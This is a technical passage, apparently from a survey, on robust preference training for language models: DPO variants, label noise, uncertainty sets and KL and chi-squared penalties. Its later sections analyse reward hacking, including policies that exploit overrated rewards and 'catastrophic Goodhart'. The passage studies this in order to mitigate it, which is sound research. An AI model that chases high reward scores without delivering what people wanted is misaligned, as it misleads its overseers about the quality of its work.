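IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MATH consists of competition problems, GPQA of science questions, and MUSR of multi-step reasoning problems. KL-DPO did much better than DPO on IFEval and MATH, but worse on MUSR for the 8B model.

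These tests are weak evidence about preference shift, because their questions have right answers and the scores don't reflect differences in taste between groups of users. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training, so a higher score for KL-DPO could mean that KL-DPO improved the model or that DPO damaged it. Damage seems likely in mathematics, where the 8B model scored 0.03 after DPO and the 3B model scored 0.08. If so, KL-DPO may have done better by preserving more of the model's existing ability, as it does in the contested example above. That would be useful, but a developer might get the same benefit from a larger $\beta$ or a shorter training run. Xu and colleagues did vary the length of training for the 1B model, and DPO scored 0.48 on IFEval after two, four and six epochs, while KL-DPO reached 0.56.

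Sahu and Wells used a test closer to the shift in prompts or preferences that this training is meant to handle. They trained on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's scores and tested on human comparisons from HH-RLHF. They counted a win when training made the human-preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Llama 1B, wins (%) | Llama 8B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
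| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KL-DPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Every robust method beat its ordinary counterpart, by 1.3 to 3.5 points, with reported errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points. The consistent direction is more persuasive than any one difference. Switching from DPO to ordinary REBEL, with no robustness added, gained about 2 points. The chi-squared form, for which the faster rate is only a conjecture, gave the best results. Someone should replicate the 8B column in particular, because its DPO row, with 72.9 per cent wins and 23.7 per cent losses, has the same figures, to the decimal, as the Llama row that Zhu and colleagues report for a model trained on different data.

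### Radius, temperature and coverage

The coverage guarantee from the first section applies only if the uncertainty set contains the distribution of future users. The convergence theorems show that $\hat\theta$ approaches the best robust policy for a given radius, but they do not show that the radius is large enough for the shift that will occur.

The algorithms also do not solve the problem for a given radius. KL-DPO takes a temperature $\tau$ as input instead of the radius $\rho$ used in the theory, and a fixed $\tau$ does not correspond to a fixed radius. In the four-record example, $\tau=1$ corresponds to a radius of 0.17. If training halves all four losses, the same temperature corresponds to a radius of about 0.04, so the protection shrinks as the model fits the data. For Wasserstein DPO, the theorem behind the penalty requires a radius that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. That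 suits sampling error, but hiring more labellers does not reduce a difference between labellers and users. Mandal and colleagues prove convergence for natural policy gradient but run PPO instead. None of the trained networks is log-linear.

In practice, developers try a few values for the radius and keep the one that scores best. This is a normal way to set a hyperparameter, but it needs test data from the new distribution. Mandal and colleagues' best radius for DPO was 0.4 on one outside test and 0.8 on the other, so a value that works on one shift may not work on the next.

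We can check coverage in the emotion experiment because the training and test preferences are both known. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the label probabilities moderate. For the same prompts and responses, the label distribution at any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is within a KL divergence of about 0.37 of the training distribution. A method with that radius would have a guarantee on the DPO loss for all of these values of $\alpha$.

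In practice, the required radius can be much larger. A KL set of any radius excludes prompts in a language that is missing from the training data. If future users resemble a known fraction $f$ of the records, the radius must be at least $\log(1/f)$ for the set to contain their distribution, which is 4.6 for a group that makes up 1 per cent. A set that large also contains every other 1 per cent of the data, and the adversary will pick the one with the highest losses, which will often be the records with wrong labels.

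## Training on wrong preference labels

Labellers sometimes mark the worse response as the better one. Such comparisons often have high losses, so KL-DPO gives them extra weight. Researchers who expect wrong labels have therefore looked for other ways to weight comparisons. *PORT* (2026) sorts many of these methods into label smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Other methods correct the loss directly or allow the adversary to change only the labels.

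### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon<1/2$ of being reversed, and that the developers know $\varepsilon$. Let $\ell_+$ be the DPO loss of a pair with the correct label and $\ell_-$ its loss with the label reversed. Ordinary training then minimises $(1-\varepsilon)\ell_++\varepsilon\ell_-$ on average, when it should minimise $\ell_+$.

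The remedy is a new loss with values $L_+$ and $L_-$ on correct and reversed labels, chosen so that the flips cancel out on average:

$$(1-\varepsilon)L_++\varepsilon L_-=\ell_+,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)L_-+\varepsilon L_+=\ell_-.$$

The second equation is there because nobody knows which response is really the better one, so the formula has to work in both cases. Solving the two equations gives

$$L_+=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+-\varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad L_-=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_--\varepsilon\,\ell_+}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

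To apply it, developers compute the DPO loss of each comparison twice, once as recorded and once reversed, and combine the two. Suppose the flip rate is 20 per cent and the policy gives the truly better response a preference probability of 0.8:

| Loss | Label correct (80%) | Label reversed (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Corrected | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.22 |

The corrected loss averages 0.22, exactly the DPO loss of the correct label, so it is unbiased.

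The corrected loss matches the clean-label loss only on average over random label flips, and a dataset usually contains each pair once. In plain DPO, the factor $1-q$ in the gradient shrinks to zero as the policy's probability $q$ for the recorded winner approaches 1. The correction adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to that factor, which is one third at a 20 per cent flip rate. A flexible enough policy could therefore lower the corrected loss without limit by pushing $q$ ever closer to 1 for every recorded winner, including the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by bounding the parameters.

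Noise also raises the amount of data needed. The error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and they reversed 40 per cent of these at random. After 1,000 steps, the policy trained with the corrected loss had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the noisy labels had 0.88. Conservative DPO, a label-smoothing method that Mitchell proposed in 2023, had 0.83. It minimises $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the loss of the recorded label plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss of the reversed one, which makes the policy less confident about every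 preference pair. The result for the corrected loss is strong, but the test used exactly the kind of noise that the method assumes.

They also trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF with an assumed flip rate of 0.1. The corrected loss raised the win rate by 51.2 per cent over the starting model's, and DPO raised it by 45.8 per cent.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Return to one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that 80 per cent of people prefer A. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, the share recorded for A is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. Plain DPO fits 0.68. With an assumed rate $\hat\varepsilon$, the corrected loss fits

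$$q=\frac{0.68-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.32 or more | pushed towards 1 |

Underestimating the rate of wrong labels leaves some of the noise uncorrected, but overestimating it is more dangerous because it turns real disagreement into near certainty.

We cannot estimate the flip rate from the labels on this pair alone. A recorded share of 68 per cent could mean that 68 per cent preferred A and nobody made mistakes, or that everyone preferred A and 32 per cent of labels were wrong. Other pairs can help narrow the estimate if several people labelled each one. For example, if 97 per cent agree on some pair, a uniform flip rate can't be much above 3 per cent. But mistakes are presumably more common on hard comparisons, so the rate is unlikely to be uniform.

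Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the noise rate by cross-validation. This can mislead, because the held-out labels usually contain the same kind of errors. In the example, a fit of 0.68 has the lowest ordinary DPO loss on such labels, so the developers would conclude that there was no noise to correct.

### Giving less weight to surprising comparisons

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid the flip rate altogether. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

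$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\tau}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss of comparison $i$. Differentiating gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$. KL-DPO has the same expression with a plus sign in the exponent. At $\tau=1$, the four losses from the previous section get these weights:

| Loss | Dr. DPO | Plain DPO | KL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
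| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Dr. DPO and KL-DPO both come from distributionally robust optimisation over a KL set, but they have opposite effects because of a difference in sign. Wu and colleagues describe the inner problem of Dr. DPO as a worst case, but it *maximises* the expected log-likelihood over the set. Log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, so the maximum is reached at the distribution where the policy's expected loss is lowest. On the four losses, which average 0.60, the Dr. DPO objective is 0.49 and the KL-DPO objective is 0.76.

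Dr. DPO is therefore an optimistic method, and the coverage guarantee from the first section does not apply to it. Wu and colleagues state an upper bound on the loss under other distributions, but their proof drops the minus sign in front of the formula, so the bound does not hold for the loss the method minimises.

Optimism is, however, a sensible response to wrong labels. At $\tau=1$, the default, $e^{-\ell}$ equals $q$, so training maximises the average probability of the recorded winners. Each comparison then affects the policy in proportion to $q(1-q)$, which is small when the policy gives the recorded winner either a very high or a very low probability. A more drastic version is the trimmed likelihood in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), which fits the reward only to the best-fitting share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. With $\varepsilon=0.25$,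 it would discard the fourth comparison.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, reversing a random share of the training labels. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each model ranked as the labellers did:

| Labels reversed | DPO | Noise-corrected DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
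| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads throughout, but its win rates are harder to interpret. When GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset, the win rate was 56.7 per cent with no added flips and 61.7 per cent with 40 per cent of the labels reversed. There is no obvious reason why wrong labels would improve the answers, so the win rates probably contain a good deal of chance variation.

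Wu and colleagues take the gain at zero added flips as a sign that the original dataset already contains wrong labels. That may be true, but the gain is weak evidence for it. The methods in the previous section, which *raise* the weight of high-loss comparisons, also reportedly beat DPO without added noise. A method can evidently beat plain DPO without the right theory of which comparisons are wrong.

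Random flips are also easy to handle because they do not favour any type of answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) adds a harder test with flips that depend on length and make shorter answers look better. Its method reduces the influence of comparisons with a large gap. It ranked HH-RLHF test pairs more accurately than other noise-robust methods under both kinds of flip, again with Pythia-2.8B.

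### Wrong labels as sparse outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own offset $\delta_i$, which can explain a surprising label without changing the reward. They minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_w)-r(x_i,y_l)+\delta_i\big)+\lambda|\delta_i|$$

over the reward and the offsets together. The penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps most offsets at zero. The best offset for a given reward has an exact formula:

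$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-\big(r(x_i,y_w)-r(x_i,y_l)\big),\;0\Big\}.$$

If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability $q$ of at least $1-\lambda$, the offset is zero. Otherwise the offset raises the probability to exactly $1-\lambda$. The comparison's pull on the reward model is then the smaller of $1-q$ and $\lambda$, so a surprising label still affects training, but its pull never exceeds $\lambda$. Under Dr. DPO at $\tau=1$, the pull instead shrinks towards zero as $q$ approaches zero.

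Their theorem allows the errors to be deliberate as well as random, as long as there are few of them. With $n$ comparisons, $k$ wrong ones and $d$ unknown rewards, the squared error of the estimated reward is at most of order $(k+d)/n$. This bound goes to zero only if the number of errors grows more slowly than the dataset. If 20 per cent of the labels are always flipped, then $k=0.2n$ and the bound doesn't go to zero, however large the dataset is.

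The theorem also doesn't show that the offsets help. It sets the penalty to $1/n$ on a loss averaged over $n$ comparisons, which is $\lambda=1$ for each comparison. At that value every estimated offset is zero, so the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training tolerates a few bounded errors, and evidence for the offsets has to come from experiments.

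Those experiments include labels from real annotators. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with no added noise, and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the results against the starting model:

| Method | Dialogue, win rate (%) | Summaries, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| DPO on filtered data | 55.1 | 62.6 |
| DPO with offsets | 64.1 | 62.1 |

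With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so gains of a little over 4 points are promising but not conclusive. The method gave non-zero offsets to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8 per cent of the summary comparisons. Claude's choices matched the human labels less often on these comparisons than on the rest. This would be expected if the labels were wrong, but Claude's choices may instead reflect the majority's preferences. DPO with offsets also beat DPO without them after the researchers reversed some labels at random.

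Tests on simulated robots covered several kinds of labelling error, including one that reverses the clearest comparisons. With a quarter of them reversed, the offsets raised the return on a running task from 9 to 21 per cent of what the true reward would give, which is still poor.

### An adversary that changes only the labels

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) return to a true worst case but apply it only to the preferences. They argue that developers can control the prompts and responses, so letting an adversary shift those makes training needlessly cautious. Preferences remain uncertain however much data they collect, because people are inconsistent and machine judges make mistakes.

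Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $s$ of the probability that A is preferred to B. Let $m$ be the policy's margin for A over B, the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. The expected loss of the pair is

$$s\,\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big)+(1-s)\,\big(-\log\sigma(-m)\big).$$

The two losses in brackets differ by exactly $|m|$. An adversary that moves an amount $c$ of probability towards the response that the policy ranks lower therefore adds $c\,|m|$ to the loss, and the whole inner problem reduces to a penalty on the margin. DPO-PRO uses a chi-squared set of radius $\rho$ around $s$, which gives

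$$c=\sqrt{\rho\,s(1-s)},$$

unless the probability reaches 0 or 1 first. At $\rho=0.1$, $c$ is 0.16 for an evenly split pair and 0.03 for a pair with 99 per cent agreement, so the policy has to be cautious mainly where people disagree.

If $s$ is exactly 0 or 1, $c$ is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. The method therefore gives no protection against wrong labels in the many human datasets that have only one label per pair. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the label 1 with $1-\epsilon$, but then every pair has the same $c$, so the method can no longer distinguish clear comparisons from doubtful ones.

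Their tests used labels from machines. They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons across many tasks, with preference probabilities from a reward model. They then mixed each probability with its reverse in proportion $\alpha$. The same reward model judged the win rates against the dataset's preferred answers:

| Method | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
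| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the other methods at every noise level, but at $\alpha=0.3$ both DPO and Dr. DPO did better. At $\alpha=0.6$ the labels favour the worse response on average, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

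In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for scheduling health workers' calls to mothers, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences. With noise at $\alpha=0.3$, DPO-PRO won 63.9 per cent of comparisons, against 45.0 per cent for DPO. Without noise, it won 35.3 per cent, against 55.0 per cent for DPO, so its caution considerably hurt performance on clean labels. DPO-PRO's win rate rose by nearly 29 points when noise was added, which suggests that the measurements are unstable.

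Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to online training, where the policy writes new responses as it learns and people or a reward model then compare them. They let the adversary change the preference probability of every pair by up to $\rho$, so $c=\rho$ throughout. The worst-case loss is exactly

$$\text{original loss}+\rho\,\mathbb E\,|m|,$$

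with the average taken over pairs that the current policy writes. They call the extra term a sensitivity penalty. Because the policy affects which pairs it covers, the objective is not convex, and they prove convergence only to a nearly stationary point. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, also obtain a margin penalty for label uncertainty, with separate radii for shifts in prompts and groups.

A radius of $\rho=\varepsilon$ is enough to cover random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, because such flips change a preference probability by $\varepsilon\,|1-2p|$, where $p$ is the true probability. It also covers systematic bias of the same size. However, training must then also account for true preferences that are closer to even than the recorded ones, which can keep the policy from learning much.

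That is what happened in Li and colleagues' main experiment, a small simulation with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with 7 parameters. They biased the labels towards responses with a certain style when style conflicted with quality. At a bias of up to 0.075, the robust method lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932. A policy identical to the reference policy has a loss of $\log 2$, which is about 0.6931. The average size of the margin before multiplying by $\beta$ fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust policy had barely moved from the reference policy. On the unbiased preferences, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, with a loss of 0.6931 against 0.6923.

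### Errors and minority views

Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 68 choose A. With a flexible policy, the methods fit these preference probabilities for A:

| Method | Setting | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | $\rho=0.1$, $s=0.68$ | 0.53 |
| Margin penalty of Li and colleagues, on this pair | $\rho=0.1$ | 0.58 |
| KL-DPO | $\tau=1$ | 0.59 |
| Conservative DPO | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.61 |
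| Plain DPO | | 0.68 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.80 |
| DPO with offsets | $\lambda=0.3$ | 0.86 |
| Dr. DPO | $\tau=1$ | pushed towards 1 |

The first four methods move the policy towards an even split, and the last three move it towards the majority. Moving towards the majority recovers people's real preferences if many of the 32 votes for B are mistakes, but it treats real preferences as noise if 32 people do prefer B. The recorded labels and the losses are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the loss cannot distinguish errors from a minority's view.

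The differences users would see depend on $\beta$. If the reference policy is indifferent between A and B, the trained policy's odds are the fitted odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, plain DPO therefore produces A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while DPO-PRO, with its fit of 0.53, produces A 79 per cent of the time.

To separate errors from disagreement, developers need to know who gave each label. If the same person reverses their choice when shown the pair again, a mistake is likely. If one group of people keeps choosing B, that looks much more like a preference, or a sign that B is the better answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the true label from their combined votes, but it assumes that every pair has one true label. An annotator with consistent but unusual tastes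 could therefore get a low reliability score, and the method would discount labels that a developer concerned about minorities would want to keep.

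## Optimising against an uncertain reward

Even with correct labels, a learned reward would still contain errors, because the comparisons include only a tiny share of possible responses. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) demonstrates this in a simulation with 8 prompts, 8 responses and a labeller who is always right. With two comparisons per prompt, both the fitted reward model and the policy trained on it ended up far from the correct ones.

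Optimising against a reward model favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is overrated by about 2.5 on average, or about 3.2 with 1,000 responses. Reward hacking means achieving a high score with little or no improvement in what people wanted. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and co-authors with 25 per cent label noise, in which picking the best-scoring of $N$ responses gave worse results once $N$ exceeded 16.

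### The adversary behind the KL penalty

RLHF already has a defence against reward hacking, the KL penalty, and it turns out to be a worst-case method. Fix a prompt, and let $\Delta(y)$ be an amount to subtract from the estimated reward of each response $y$. For any policy,

$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\max_\Delta\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

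To see why, let $q(y)$ be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$. Expanding the logarithms shows that the left-hand side exceeds the expression in braces by exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|q)$, which is never negative and is zero when $q=\pi$. Subtracting both sides from the expected reward gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_\Delta\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]+\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

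The left-hand side is the RLHF objective. On the right-hand side, an adversary changes the rewards, subject to a penalty that rises steeply for large reductions. The adversary's best choice is $\Delta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which makes the penalty zero.

In an example with $\beta=0.1$, the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, and the trained policy gives them with probabilities $0.9$ and $0.1$. The adversary lowers the favoured response's reward by $0.1\log 1.8=0.059$ and raises the other's by $0.1\log 5=0.161$. The trained policy's expected reward falls by $0.9\times0.059-0.1\times0.161=0.037$, which equals its KL penalty.

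This policy is optimal when the favoured response has an estimated lead of 0.22. The adversary's two changes add up to 0.22 and cancel the lead, so no other policy would do better against the changed rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) relates this to the indifference condition of game theory and extends the analysis to MDPs and a wider family of divergences.

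The adversary's charge can also become a hard limit. Ichihara and colleagues state this version for text generation: the KL-regularised policy has the best worst-case expected reward over all changes with

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

The penalty that keeps the policy near the reference therefore also defines an uncertainty set of rewards. In the two-response example, no member of the set lowers either reward by more than 0.069. A larger $\beta$ enlarges the set. Brekelmans and colleagues stress this because plots in earlier work had suggested that stronger regularisation might reduce robustness.

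The limit rules out reward models that overrate the reference policy's responses on average. That matters less than it seems, because an error shared by all responses does not affect which policy is better. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ the actual error. Rearranging the formula gives a bound on the true improvement over the reference policy:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-b,\qquad b=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta].$$

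If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $b=\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. For $\sigma=0.1$, $b$ is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\beta=0.01$, so the bound quickly becomes useless as the penalty weakens.

### Uncertain rewards in a Markov decision process

Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle than uncertain transitions. With a known transition kernel, the return is

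$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for doing so. The return is linear in the rewards, and Grand-Clément shows how much follows from this. For any compact set of rewards, rectangular or not, some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomise. If the set is also convex, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. For a finite list of candidate rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, a linear program finds the robust policy:

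$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the visit counts that some policy can produce. Without rectangularity, the best policy may still depend on the starting state, as with uncertain transitions. Learning from past payments can raise the guarantee only if the set is not convex, whereas learning about transitions could help even with a convex set.

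When a language model answers a single prompt, the transitions are known, so optimising against an uncertain reward belongs to this easier class. Agents that use tools may face uncertain transitions as well as uncertain rewards. Derman and co-authors treat both together in "twice regularised" MDPs, and Wiesemann cites their work for the view that robust MDPs are regularised MDPs.

The idea is simple when Euclidean length measures the deviations. In a given state, let the vector of rewards for all actions deviate from its estimate by at most $\alpha$, and let the table of next-state probabilities deviate by at most $\kappa$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst rewards cost the policy $\alpha\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|$ and the worst transitions cost it $\gamma\kappa\|v\|\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|$, where $v$ lists the values of all states. The robust Bellman equation becomes

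$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big]-\big(\alpha+\gamma\kappa\|v\|\big)\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\Big\}.$$

One penalty comes from the rewards and the other from the transitions. The method is fast because no inner minimisation is left. The resulting value is a valid lower bound even though, as Ho and colleagues object, the adversary can choose impossible transition kernels, because a realistic adversary could do less harm.

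With two actions, the length $\|\pi\|$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses between them with equal probability, so the penalty favours spreading probability across both. If $\alpha=0.1$, $\kappa=0$ and the choice doesn't affect future rewards, the policy always takes the better action once its estimated reward is at least 0.1 higher. A KL-regularised policy, by contrast, keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy might give.

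### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL bound depends on the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ under the reference policy, and this average can be infinite. That happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. In 2024, Kwa and co-authors named the failure that can result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit them with identifying conditions under which it is likely in RLHF.

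A short construction shows the problem. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the reference policy's responses by more than $t$ is $t^{-3}$, for every $t$ above 1. Consider a policy that copies the reference policy, except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks one of the responses overrated by more than $t$. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most $3\epsilon\log t$, while its average score rises by about $1.5\,\epsilon t$:

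| Overrated by more than | Share of answers changed | KL divergence, at most | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1% | 0.28 | 150 |
| $10^6$ | 0.1% | 0.041 | 1,500 |
| $10^8$ | 0.01% | 0.006 | 15,000 |

The score grows without limit as the divergence shrinks to zero, so no value of $\beta$ prevents this growth. The policy hardly ever departs from the reference, so if true rewards are bounded, the true average barely changes even though training appears to succeed. The construction does not show that the policy becomes worse than the reference.

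Real reward models give finite scores, and developers can cap them, but a finite version of the problem remains. Suppose one kind of response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the reward model overrates it while scoring everything else correctly and equally. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives such responses 2.2 per cent of the time if they are overrated by 1, and 99.8 per cent of the time if they are overrated by 2. The probability reaches one half when the error is about $\beta\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference probability, which is about 1.4 here. A cap protects the policy only if it keeps the error below that value.

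### Chi-squared penalties

Penalising the chi-squared divergence gives protection against a wider class of errors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta]\big|\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. The bound needs only a finite variance. In the heavy-tailed example $\sigma$ is about 0.87, and the first policy in the table would incur a penalty of about 8,700 for a gain of 150. With a tail of $t^{-2}$ the variance would be infinite and the bound would say nothing.

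Suppose that $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimated reward minus this penalty. Applying the inequality to $\hat\pi$ and to any competitor $\tilde\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}[r^*]-2\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays close to the reference policy. The guarantee is weak for comparisons with a policy whose best answers are ones the reference policy almost never gives.

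Huang and co-authors apply the chi-squared divergence to offline preference training in chi-squared preference optimisation (2024). It follows the DPO derivation with the penalty $\beta\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\tfrac12\chi^2\big)$. Solving for the reward now gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\text{a constant for each prompt},$$

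where DPO has only the logarithm. The one-in-a-million responses that were overrated by 2 would now have a probability of about 0.002 per cent, instead of 99.8. They would be just as rare if they really were that good. A guarantee for this method needs the reference policy to produce good responses often enough for the data to contain them. It also needs the Bradley-Terry model to hold and the policy to be flexible enough to represent the solution.

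The bounds so far take the size of the error as given. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead assume that the estimated reward has a known correlation $c$ with the true one on the reference policy's behaviour, an idea they take from Laidlaw and co-authors. Their uncertainty set contains every reward with that correlation. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then $c\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,e$, where $e$ is uncorrelated with $\hat r$, and the adversary can choose any such $e$. The worst case is

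$$c\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2}.$$

If the set contains the true reward, this is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference.

As an example, take responses A, B and C, equally likely under the reference policy, with scaled scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The table gives the guaranteed improvement in standard deviations of the true reward:

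| Policy | Average score | $c=0.4$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.22 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| A two thirds of the time, otherwise B | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Always choosing the top-scoring response could be worse than no training if the correlation is below 0.5. The mixed policy is the robust choice up to a correlation of about 0.87. It drops the lowest-scoring response and keeps B as frequent as before.

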